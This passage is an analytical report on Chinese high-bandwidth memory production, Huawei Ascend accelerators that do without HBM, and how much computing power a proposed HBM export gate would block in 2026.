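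Wang and colleagues nevertheless call stacking the major obstacle. Their own numbers put the larger loss earlier: 65 percent of the dies fail before stacking, and 30 percent of the eight-layer stacks fail afterwards. Stacking becomes more of a problem as the number of layers grows, because the losses multiply:

overall yield = share of dies that work × (chance that one layer survives stacking)^(number of layers)

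If 70 percent of eight-layer stacks survive, each layer has a 95.6 percent chance of surviving, since 0.956⁸ is about 0.70. At the same rate per layer, 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks survive.

| | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that work before stacking | 35% | 35% |
| Stacks that survive | 70% | 59% |
| Overall yield | 25% | 21% |
| Dies printed per working stack | 33 | 59 |

The calculation assumes that every layer is equally risky, but taller stacks warp more and trap more heat, so the real figure for twelve layers is probably worse.

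It also assumes that CXMT tests its dies and stacks only good ones. If CXMT stacked untested dies, all eight would work in only about one stack out of 4,400. With testing, it loses 65 percent of its dies however tall the stack is.

Better bonding alone would not bring CXMT's yield close to SK hynix's. If each layer had a 99 percent chance of surviving bonding, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks would work, but the overall yield would rise only from 25 to 32 percent. To reach 70 percent, CXMT would have to make much better dies, and die production is where it most needs controlled equipment.

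### From wafers to accelerators

Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. From these it estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, all in the smaller version with four 24-gigabyte stacks. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

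1. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would come to 360,000 wafers. But CXMT reaches that rate only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Epoch AI finds that these two adjustments together cut the output to a quarter, which corresponds to 90,000 wafers.
2. A standard wafer has room for about 500 dies of the size HBM uses, so CXMT prints 45 million dies.
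3. At an overall yield of 25 percent, about 11 million of the dies end up in working stacks. With eight dies in each, that makes 1.4 million stacks.
4. Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's stacks. XMC adds a tenth of CXMT's output, which brings Huawei's total to 1.2 million.
5. Those stacks fill 300,000 packages. If 80 percent of the packages work, Huawei has 240,000 accelerators.

This result matches Epoch AI's more closely than its inputs justify. The calculation approximates the number of dies per wafer from die size, and its third step uses the yield that Wang and colleagues assume for HBM3.

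AI Frontiers made a much higher guess: about 7 million HBM dies, enough for 600,000 AI chips. These figures are consistent only if "dies" means finished stacks. Seven million stacks would fill 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, and about 610,000 of those would work at the 70 percent packaging yield AI Frontiers assumes. Seven million single DRAM dies would make only 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 working accelerators at the same yield.

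The two estimates differ more in stacks than in accelerators, because AI Frontiers assumes eight stacks per accelerator and Epoch AI only four. AI Frontiers' estimate comes to seven million stacks, nearly five times the 1.4 million in the third step. Timing can account for most of the difference. If CXMT had run 30,000 wafers a month all year, without the five-month wait for wafers to be finished, it would have made 5.6 million stacks at the same yield. The higher figure is therefore plausible as a yearly rate that CXMT could reach soon, but not as its actual output in 2026.

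Even 1.4 million stacks may be too many for 2026. For Epoch AI's estimate to hold, CXMT would have to supply hundreds of thousands of HBM stacks that year, but by late November of that year no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Four stacks that performed like standard HBM3 would deliver about 3.3 terabytes per second, less than the 950DT's 4, so CXMT would also have to supply faster memory or a custom design.

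Output should grow substantially over the next two years. The table is based on 2026 yields and steady growth in the number of wafers from one December to the next. It also uses Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall to 70 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028, because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers will want more of it.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
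| CXMT wafers in finished accelerators | 90,000 | 385,000 | 730,000 |
| Working CXMT stacks | 1.4 million | 6.0 million | 11.3 million |
| Stacks for Huawei, with XMC | 1.2 million | 4.8 million | 8.5 million |
| Accelerators with four stacks | 240,000 | 960,000 | 1.7 million |

The last row overstates the number of accelerators Huawei will build, because its later models need more memory. Huawei's roadmap gives the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 3.6 times as much as the 950DT. Better yields would allow more accelerators. At a 50 percent yield, CXMT would get twice as many stacks from the same wafers.

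HBM may also stop being the main constraint. Epoch AI treats its figures as upper limits because SMIC might make too few logic dies, or packagers might have too little capacity, to use all the available memory.

### Whether denial speeds up Chinese production

A ban on foreign HBM gives CXMT customers it might not otherwise have. Wang and colleagues believe that Chinese accelerator designers would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it. If Korean memory were on open sale, few would pay more for a slower product from CXMT, which discards three-quarters of what it makes.

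Scarcity changes that, because buyers who pay high prices for cards can cover the cost of a lot of wasted memory. Huawei quoted more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card in September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), summarising Reuters. Epoch AI had assumed around $20,000. At a yield of 25 percent, a wafer gives CXMT about 15 working eight-layer stacks. If they sold for the $4,000 each that a Shenzhen broker quoted for smuggled HBM3E, the wafer would bring in about $60,000. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses in its smuggling estimate, 15 stacks of 24 gigabytes would bring in about $5,400.

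Reuters' sources say CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E despite low yields because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough advanced memory to increase their output.

Toolmakers are also responding to demand from China. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in hybrid bonders, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. This is weaker evidence about HBM, since Huawei also wants hybrid bonding for stacking logic dies.

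But China was working towards its own HBM before the ban. Reuters reports that CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and the controls arrived only that December. Chinese companies had expected restrictions since early 2024, though, and may have started the work for that reason. Hefei's support for a domestic DRAM industry, however, began eight years before the ban.

CXMT's finances also give little sign that it is rushing to make HBM. The prospectus for its share listing does not mention HBM. It assigns about 70 percent of 29.5 billion yuan to production lines and DRAM upgrades, and the rest to research. Ordinary DRAM currently earns CXMT higher margins than HBM would. In the first quarter of 2026, its operating margin reached about 70 percent, almost entirely on ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues still expect CXMT to give more wafers to HBM, but attribute much of the increase to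 government pressure.

The controls on finished HBM have probably led CXMT to spend more wafers on HBM than it otherwise would. They have done less to improve its yield, which depends on tools and experience that money cannot buy quickly. The memory controls and the tool controls work against each other to some extent, because the former give CXMT a protected market that the latter make it harder for CXMT to serve.

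So far China has lost much more memory than it has replaced. Before the controls took effect, Chinese companies were buying about 8 million stacks a year, although partly to stockpile. CXMT's 1.4 million stacks in 2026 are less than a fifth of that. If CXMT's output grows as shown in the table, it would pass 8 million a year only in 2028, more than three years after the controls began. By then, Chinese designers will want far more memory than they did in 2024.

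At least on paper, an HBM gate would give China less incentive to make its own HBM than the present ban does. The ban pushes commercial demand towards Chinese memory, but a gate would draw customers away from CXMT, because Chinese designers could buy Korean HBM by building in the required features. Beijing might well subsidise CXMT anyway to avoid depending on a foreign certificate.

### The outlook to 2030

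SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2028. Its share of working stacks would be lower unless its yields caught up with those of other HBM makers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei will get from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028.

CXMT aims to hold 30 percent of the DRAM market by 2030, three times its present share of DRAM revenue. *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company is planning a sixth very large fab, with access to advanced tools as the main constraint. Epoch AI reports that analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030. If it also raised HBM from 9 percent of its wafers to more than 30 percent, it could start about 300,000 HBM wafers a month, ten times as many as at the end of 2026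 and more than a third of the world's likely HBM wafer starts in 2028.

Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for all Chinese makers together, with 2 million DRAM wafers a month and 30 percent of them used for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, or 18 times the level at the end of 2026. For comparison, China's total DRAM capacity in 2030 will be 1.4 million wafers a month by some estimates.

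Both forecasts depend on a steady supply of equipment. Without EUV, CXMT relies heavily on immersion lithography machines, the most capable deep-ultraviolet machines and one of the MATCH Act's original targets. If the final law stops new sales and allied governments follow, CXMT would have to expand with the machines it has and whatever Chinese toolmakers can supply. If the law also stops servicing, CXMT's existing lines would gradually become less productive. The effect on HBM would depend on the Chinese government's priorities, because at 350,000 wafers a month, CXMT could move many more of them from phone memory to HBM without buying another lithography machine. It would still need more equipment to etch and fill the vertical connections.

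The quality of Chinese HBM should also improve. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's roadmap that Huawei expects Chinese memory to reach a level between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028. SK hynix and Samsung already sell HBM4, so China would remain behind, but this memory would be fast enough for accelerators well beyond the H100.

This timetable is a problem for an HBM gate. In 2026 the three established makers could deny an uncertified Chinese fab most of the HBM it wants. By 2028 CXMT may supply several million stacks a year, and by 2030 perhaps tens of millions. Even if work began now, a lock in the base die would not be in wide use before 2032, and CXMT would have no reason to add one to its own stacks.

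## Accelerators that do without HBM

The first premise of the backstop argument is that an accelerator needs HBM to matter. Freed and colleagues write only that most leading AI chips use it. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, on sale since March 2026, is probably an exception. It has as much memory as the 910C of 2025 but half the bandwidth, and Epoch AI believes the memory is not HBM. How much performance an accelerator loses without HBM depends on its workload.

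### The roofline model

An accelerator fetches data from memory and does arithmetic on it at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets its speed. Engineers describe this with the roofline model:

achieved rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a task requires for each byte fetched. The achieved calculation rate rises with this number until it reaches the chip's peak, which happens when operations per byte equals the peak arithmetic rate divided by the memory bandwidth. Bandwidth limits tasks that do fewer operations per byte than this ratio, and arithmetic speed limits the rest.

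The table gives the ratio for calculations with 8-bit numbers, a format called FP8. One PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Accelerator | Peak rate at FP8 | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1.0 PFLOP/s | 1.6 TB/s | 625 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1.0 PFLOP/s | 4.0 TB/s | 250 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 PFLOP/s | 3.35 TB/s | 591 |

The two Ascend chips use the same logic dies, and their peak rates here are round numbers. Glenn Lockwood's public notes on AI hardware give more exact rates from Huawei's white paper, 0.919 PFLOP/s for the best 950PR and 1.034 PFLOP/s for the best 950DT. Using these rates changes the ratios only slightly, to 574 and 259.

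The 950PR's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is close to the H100's because its logic dies and its memory are both slower, the dies about half as fast and the memory less than half. Pairing the same memory with the H100's logic die would raise the ratio to about 1,240, and much of the die's arithmetic capacity would go unused in many tasks. Slow memory therefore limits a slow logic die less than a fast one. This undermines the first premise for the fabs that an HBM gate is supposed to catch, since SMIC's dies are slow.

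On paper, two 950PRs roughly match one H100 in arithmetic and bandwidth, and they have 256 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80. But they need twice as many packages and links, and more electricity. The Atlas 350, a card with a slightly reduced 950PR, draws up to 600 watts, so a pair could draw 1,200, compared with 700 for an H100.

### Reading prompts and writing answers

In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight it fetches for many tokens. A language model does about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. At FP8 a weight takes up one byte, so a prompt of 313 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, requires about 625 operations per byte of weights fetched. On longer prompts, arithmetic speed limits the 950PR more than memory bandwidth does.

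Take a model with 70 billion weights and a prompt of 10,000 tokens. Prefill needs 1.4 thousand trillion operations, which take either Ascend about 1.4 seconds at its peak rate. Reading the weights takes the 950PR 44 milliseconds and the 950DT 18, and both do it while they calculate. The slower memory makes almost no difference. (Real prefill also moves intermediate results to and from memory, so the threshold is somewhat higher than 313 tokens.)

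Decode is much harder on slow memory, because each token requires a new read of the weights. TrendForce notes that a model with 70 billion weights needs only 35 gigabytes if it stores them in FP4, a 4-bit format. The limit for a single user is then:

- Ascend 950PR: 1,600 ÷ 35 = 46 tokens per second
- Ascend 950DT: 4,000 ÷ 35 = 114 tokens per second

These sizes are realistic for a current model. M4, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion weights but uses only 66 billion for each token, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). At four bits per weight, those 66 billion take up 33 gigabytes.

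Operators can serve many users with each read of the weights. If the accelerator had to read only the weights, a 950PR serving 313 users would generate about 14,300 tokens per second in total, as many as a 950DT, because arithmetic would limit both. Each 950PR user would still get only 46 tokens per second.

In practice the accelerator must also read each user's KV cache, which is a stored record of their conversation, and users cannot share one. The table assumes one gigabyte per conversation.

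| Users at once | Data read per step | 950PR: tokens per second per user (total) | 950DT: tokens per second per user (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 GB | 44 (44) | 111 (111) |
| 20 | 55 GB | 29 (580) | 73 (1,450) |
| 60 | 95 GB | 17 (1,010) | 42 (2,530) |
| 90 | 125 GB | 13 (1,150) | 32 (2,880) |

With 90 users, the 950PR's memory is nearly full, and bandwidth still limits both accelerators. Batching raises the 950PR's output 26-fold, but for long conversations an operator would still need two and a half 950PRs to match the output of one 950DT.

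Models like M4 gain less from batching than the table suggests. They consist of many "experts", and each token goes to only a few. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so a larger batch also requires reading more weights.

An operator can speed up a single user's answer by dividing the model among several accelerators, each of which reads only its share of the weights. Eight 950PRs could in principle generate 366 tokens per second for one user. But they have to exchange partial results at every layer, and Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the delay of each small message matters more here than the capacity of the link. If the model has 80 layers and each needs two exchanges of 10 microseconds, the speed falls to about 230 tokens per second, which is still twice the limit of a single 950DT but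 requires eight 950PRs.

### Training at lower bandwidth

Most training resembles prefill in that accelerators process huge batches of text in parallel, so each weight they fetch is used for thousands of tokens. A batch of 8,000 tokens per accelerator requires around 16,000 operations per byte of weights at FP8, which is 25 times the 950PR's ratio of compute to memory bandwidth.

The weight update does little arithmetic per byte, but it is short. If each accelerator reads and rewrites 100 gigabytes of training state, the update takes about 125 milliseconds on a 950PR and 50 on a 950DT. The difference is less than 1 percent of a ten-second training step.

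Memory capacity can be a tighter constraint. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, because it keeps a more precise copy of each weight and several running averages. A model with 70 billion weights then needs 1.12 terabytes, not counting intermediate results, which would take nine 950PRs, eight 950DTs or fourteen H100s to hold. Training a model of M4's size this way would take about 44 terabytes, or more than 340 950PRs. The 950PR is not at a real disadvantage here, because cheaper kinds of memory provide plenty of capacity.

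Accelerators that train one model together must also exchange data constantly. According to Epoch AI, an Ascend 950 can send about 1 terabyte per second to its neighbours, slightly more than Nvidia's Blackwell. The Atlas 350 uses only a fraction of this. When four cards connect to one another directly, the rate is 159 gigabytes per second in each direction by Lockwood's figures, so moving 10 gigabytes takes 63 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds at 1 terabyte per second. Huawei's largest system of this generation, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can connect up to 8,192 accelerators, but Huawei's product page lists 950DTs for it. For customers who want to train large models on 950PRs, the links between cards may be a bigger obstacle than the memory.

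Patel and colleagues take a much harsher view of slow memory. In September 2025 they wrote that LPDDR and GDDR, the memory used in phones and graphics cards, are "not suitable" for leading models trained with modern reinforcement learning, or for large-scale inference. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of decode, because the model writes many long answers, which a program scores so that the training algorithm can adjust the weights. Suppose writing these answers takes up 60 percent of a run on 950DTs. On 950PRs they would take two and a half times as long to write, and the whole run would take 1.9 times as long. That is a serious slowdown, but a developer with enough accelerators could tolerate it, or send only the writing to accelerators with HBM.

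The best-known training failure on Huawei hardware came when DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Ascends of that time had HBM, and Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software, so the failure is weak evidence about memory.

### What memory the 950PR contains

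Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as HBM. TrendForce notes that the company has not disclosed where or how it is made. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* calls HiBL 1.0 "HBM-like" and the cheaper of Huawei's two memory types.

Epoch AI gives several reasons to think the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM. The 950PR was in volume production in early 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of accelerators. The memory's low bandwidth is also consistent with LPDDR. A purported photograph of the package shows two logic dies in the middle, with large modules above and below them. These modules appear to be the memory, and they are too far from the dies for HBM's short wires.

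The smaller version of the 950PR, used in the Atlas 350, supports this reading. It has 112 gigabytes of memory at 1.4 terabytes per second, exactly seven-eighths of the full version's capacity and bandwidth. This suggests that the full version has eight equal units, each with 16 gigabytes and 200 gigabytes per second. A standard HBM stack with 1,024 data connections would reach that bandwidth with each connection running at only 1.6 gigabits per second, well below even HBM2's 2.4. LPDDR5 at its usual 6.4 gigabits per second would need 256 connections.

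Epoch AI also considers the possibility that CXMT designed a custom memory for Huawei, partway between ordinary DRAM and HBM. A designer who buys from a single supplier has little reason to follow an industry standard. Such a hybrid could have any number of connections, so the bandwidth figures don't rule it out.

Whether US law would count the memory as HBM depends on its area, whatever Huawei calls it. At 200 gigabytes per second, a unit falls below the legal threshold for bandwidth density if it covers more than 100 square millimetres. An HBM2 stack covers about 92 square millimetres, so a compact hybrid could narrowly meet the definition. If the photograph is genuine, the large modules in it probably do not.

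The answer does not affect CXMT's sales within China, which the export rule does not cover. It would matter if a Chinese designer wanted to buy similar memory from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. Those companies can sell standard LPDDR to most Chinese customers without an HBM licence, although Huawei is on the Entity List.

### Memory from phones and graphics cards

Accelerators used LPDDR long before the 950PR. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) describes Meta's second-generation MTIA as combining LPDDR5 with on-chip memory. *ODMA* (2025) gives another example, the MLU370 series from the Chinese designer Cambricon.

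Ma and Patterson's rough figures for the main kinds of memory show what it would take to match one modest HBM4 stack, which delivers about 1.6 terabytes per second.

| Memory | Units needed | Total capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 1 | 48 GB | 40 W |
| LPDDR5 module | 32 | 512 GB | 96 W |
| DDR5 server module | 32 | 2,048 GB | 384 W |

LPDDR uses about two and a half times as much energy as HBM for the same bandwidth and takes up far more room. But it provides much more capacity, which helps with large models and long conversations.

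LPDDR also performs poorly on scattered reads. *ODMA* explains that common serving software breaks each KV cache into pieces and puts them wherever there is space, which works well with HBM. On LPDDR accelerators, fetching many small pieces uses much less of the bandwidth than reading one continuous block, so *ODMA* proposes different ways of allocating memory. Huawei has reduced the Ascend 950's minimum memory read from 512 bytes to 128, so a program that needs only 128 bytes no longer wastes three-quarters of each read.

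CXMT can make LPDDR in quantity. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, which need 96 million gigabytes of memory. Even if a wafer of LPDDR held no more than a wafer of HBM dies, about 1,500 gigabytes before losses, this would take 64,000 wafers, a quarter of what CXMT processed in one month at the end of 2025. Foreign makers could supply the memory if CXMT could not. The same amount would equip 8 million phones with 12 gigabytes each, too few to stand out in a market of more than a billion phones a year. Extending an HBM gate to LPDDR would therefore require tracking memory through the whole phone industry.

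LPDDR is getting faster too. CXMT has announced volume production of LPDDR6, at 12.8 gigabits per second per connection, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the 950PR really has 2,048 connections at 6.4 gigabits per second, a successor with as many LPDDR6 connections could reach about 3 terabytes per second, close to an H100. Its designer would still have to send such fast signals over longer wires than HBM uses.

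GDDR7 is faster per chip, at 128 gigabytes per second, so 13 chips would match the 950PR's bandwidth. Epoch AI compares the 950PR with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card that uses GDDR7 and has the same bandwidth and peak FP4 rate. The main drawback is capacity, since 13 chips of 3 gigabytes each would hold only 39 gigabytes. The RTX Pro 6000 needs 32 chips to reach 96 gigabytes.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make GDDR7, so governments could in theory extend a check on HBM supply to cover it. They would then have to oversee the supply of ordinary graphics cards, and anyone could still buy the cards and remove the memory chips.

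### Memory on the logic die

An uncertified fab could avoid memory makers by using static random-access memory (SRAM), which is extremely fast and holds data in the same kind of transistors that do the arithmetic. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* lists a processor from the British company Graphcore with 900 megabytes of SRAM at 45 terabytes per second, and the WSE-3, a wafer-sized chip from the American company Cerebras, with 44 gigabytes.

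SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. On a 7-nanometre-class process, one bit occupies about 0.027 square micrometres, so 35 gigabytes would cover roughly 7,600 square millimetres before any wiring. That is nearly ten times the area of the Ascend 950's two logic dies. A designer who chose SRAM would avoid the HBM shortage but use more of SMIC's advanced wafer capacity, which is also limited.

Large models make this worse. All of M4's weights take up about 1,370 gigabytes at four bits each, which would fill 32 Cerebras wafers and leave no room for conversations. Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone is not enough. Cerebras and Groq, another American company, both tried using only SRAM but had to add external DRAM as language models grew.

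### DRAM on top of the logic die

HBM sits beside the logic die, so all its wires must cross the die's edge. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edge, so computing capacity grows faster than the number of connections to memory. Bonding DRAM directly onto the face of the logic die lets the number of connections grow with the area. With enough connections, ordinary DRAM could deliver more bandwidth than HBM.

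Heat is a major problem because the memory covers the surface through which the logic die would normally cool. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic at a lower speed and voltage, which reduces decode performance only slightly because decode needs little arithmetic. The design might therefore suit a fab with a weak logic process better than it suits TSMC.

China has some of the necessary skills. YMTC, its leading maker of flash memory, already joins wafers by hybrid bonding, and export controls do not cover most of the bonding tools. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the memory Huawei will present in February 2027 has 4,096 data connections and five layers of silicon, joined as whole wafers. Four such stacks could supply the bandwidth a 950DT needs with each connection running at only about 2 gigabits per second. This memory is still a kind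 of HBM, however.

Bonding whole wafers prevents CXMT from discarding bad dies before bonding, so every die in a stack has to work. If 85 percent of the dies in each layer work, 44 percent of five-layer stacks do. At the 35 percent that Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM dies, only about one stack in 190 would work without spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

None of this is likely to produce an Ascend with DRAM on its logic die soon. Huawei plans to bond logic dies to each other first, and Epoch AI expects the earliest Ascend with such stacking in 2030.

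### Flash as a partial replacement

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is a newer idea for stacking flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, the way HBM is stacked. Ma and Patterson give one stack a capacity of about 512 gigabytes and the same read speed as their HBM4 stack. But flash takes microseconds to respond and wears out with repeated writing. It can hold weights, which do not change while a model is in use, but not a KV cache, which grows with every token.

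*FlashAccel* (2026) reports that adding six HBF stacks to a graphics processor with HBM raised its output to 2.49 times that of the same processor with HBM alone, provided that each step took no more than 100 milliseconds. Ma and Patterson say HBF cannot replace all HBM because a system still needs normal DRAM. But LPDDR is normal DRAM, so a designer might combine it with HBF and use no HBM. Nobody appears to have built such an accelerator.

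LPDDR can also stretch a small supply of HBM. *Accelerating LLM Inference via Dynamic KV Cache Placement in Heterogeneous Memory System* (2025) describes some Nvidia systems in which the graphics processor accesses LPDDR5X attached to the central processor at up to 900 gigabytes per second. It recommends dividing the KV cache between HBM and LPDDR5X. A Chinese designer could similarly build accelerators with two HBM stacks instead of four and put less urgent data in LPDDR.

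### Dividing prefill and decode between accelerators

An operator can run prefill on accelerators without HBM and reserve those with HBM for decode. Huawei designed the 950PR and 950DT for this arrangement. After a 950PR processes the prompt, it sends the KV cache to a 950DT, which generates the answer. Sending one gigabyte takes about 1 millisecond over the fastest links and 16 milliseconds over an ordinary server connection. Both times are short compared with the prefill.

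How much HBM this saves depends on the balance between prompts and answers. The table assumes the 70-billion-weight model in FP4, a peak rate of 2 PFLOP/s and 60 users per 950DT.

| Request | Prefill time | 950DT time for decode | Share of 950DT time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-token prompt, 500-token answer | 0.70 s | 0.20 s | 78% |
| 500-token prompt, 5,000-token answer | 0.035 s | 1.98 s | 2% |

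In the first case, which resembles summarising a long document, adding three or four 950PRs per 950DT could let the same number of 950DTs serve four and a half times as many requests. In the second case, which resembles a model reasoning at length before it answers, 950PRs would hardly help. Ma and Patterson identify reasoning models as one of the trends that put more strain on memory.

American companies are interested in the same division. *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, from the investment newsletter Convequity, described Nvidia's planned Rubin CPX as a prefill accelerator with GDDR memory. Epoch AI says it would not be surprised if American AI labs were already using the RTX Pro 6000 for prefill. Designers with access to the best HBM evidently see a use for accelerators without it, when used alongside accelerators that have it.

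### Results in use

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of a leading model's performance on the 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* reports Huawei's claim that the card has 2.87 times the FP4 throughput of Nvidia's H20. That figure covers only arithmetic, and the H20 has no native support for FP4. The H20's memory is 2.9 times as fast as the Atlas 350's, so the H20 would probably be faster in decode.

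The most recent figures are for the version with HBM. MiniMax says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second on each of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, as many as rival models do on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The comparison is between different models as well as different chips, so M4's efficiency may account for much of the result. MiniMax also moved the KV cache to solid-state drives to get around the limits of HBM.

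At 4 terabytes per second, a 950DT can read only 2.5 gigabytes for each of those 1,589 tokens, while the weights M4 uses for a token take up about 33 gigabytes at four bits each. Each weight it reads must therefore be used for at least 13 tokens on average. If bandwidth is the only limit, a 950PR running the same software would reach about 640 tokens per second. That is slow for what the electricity would cost, but the service would still be useful.

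Software developers may reduce the need for bandwidth further. Radar Digital's *MiniMax M4* (2026) describes the model's architecture as less dependent on HBM. Epoch AI notes that such advances could make other kinds of memory more practical for Huawei but would also help Nvidia.

### What Huawei does with scarce HBM

Huawei's decisions are evidence that HBM is still very valuable. It puts the HBM it can get into the 950DT, for the work that needs bandwidth most. The next version, the Ascend 960DT, will have much more. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists it with 288 gigabytes at 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT. Matching that bandwidth with LPDDR5X would take about 140 packages. Lockwood notes that Huawei has brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027.

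The Chinese government seems to agree about the value of HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks it asked the US to relax export controls on HBM, not to allow more access to TSMC or lithography machines. Chinese buyers would also be unlikely to pay $4,000 for a smuggled unit of HBM3E if LPDDR worked nearly as well.

But Huawei has not treated the 950PR as a stopgap. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that a successor, the 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, will have twice the FP4 performance Huawei had previously indicated. Epoch AI found no sign in Huawei's published memory specifications through 2029 that the company intends to keep using LPDDR, but adds that a severe shortage could change this. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is considering as little as 192 gigabytes for its Rubin Ultra, after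 early reports of a terabyte.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million for the year. About 750,000 of those have HBM, some of it stockpiled or smuggled, and the other 750,000 are 950PRs. The forecast was right about accelerators with HBM, but the 950PR made it too low for the total.

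## How much computing power would still get through

Under the fifth premise, the other four can partly fail as long as the accelerators produced as a result have less total computing power than the foundry mandate is meant to prevent. Huawei is the natural test case because it is China's largest accelerator designer and now relies mainly on SMIC for its logic dies. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with a combined peak computing power equal to that of 880,000 H100s. Without any foreign HBM, it could still have made the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s.

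### Huawei's 2026 output by source of memory

Epoch AI converts accelerators to H100-equivalents by dividing each one's peak FP8 rate by the H100's. Either version of the Ascend 950 counts as 0.51. The older 910C doesn't natively support FP8, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit rates instead, and Epoch AI's total implies about 0.79 for each 910C. The 910C counts for more partly because its two logic dies are about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950's two are about 400 each.

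| Accelerator | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents | With a perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 | 0 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 500,000 |

The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, but Epoch AI did not publish it. The calculation assumes that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had refused to supply any HBM for uncertified accelerators before Chinese companies began to stockpile, and that no stacks leaked. That refusal would have removed about 380,000 H100-equivalents, or 43 percent of the total.

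A gate that started later would have removed much less, even with perfect enforcement.

| Start of a perfect gate | Removed from 2026 output | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stockpiling | 380,000 | 500,000 |
| 31 December 2024 | 160,000 | 720,000 |
| 1 January 2026 | 40,000 | 840,000 |

In the second case, Huawei would have kept enough stockpiled memory for 280,000 910Cs. In the third, it would have lost only the memory smuggled in 2026. Even that loss might not have reduced its arithmetic capacity, because both versions of the 950 use the same logic dies, and Huawei could have paired the dies meant for 80,000 950DTs with the slower memory of the 950PR.

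Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is speculative, but it affects only what the gate would have removed. The 500,000 left over depends on Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs and on the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. The 950DT figure looks doubtful because Downing found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume in late November. Without those 950DTs, the remainder would be 380,000. If Huawei also made only 500,000 950PRs, the remainder would be about 250,000.

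These are peak rates, and Huawei's accelerators probably achieve a smaller share of their peak than Nvidia's do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. Its peak rate is 79 percent of the H100's. If the 950 fell short by the same proportion, the 500,000 would be worth about 380,000 H100s in use.

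On the other hand, the total omits China's other designers. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI computing production at 80 percent, which implies that all Chinese designers together will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

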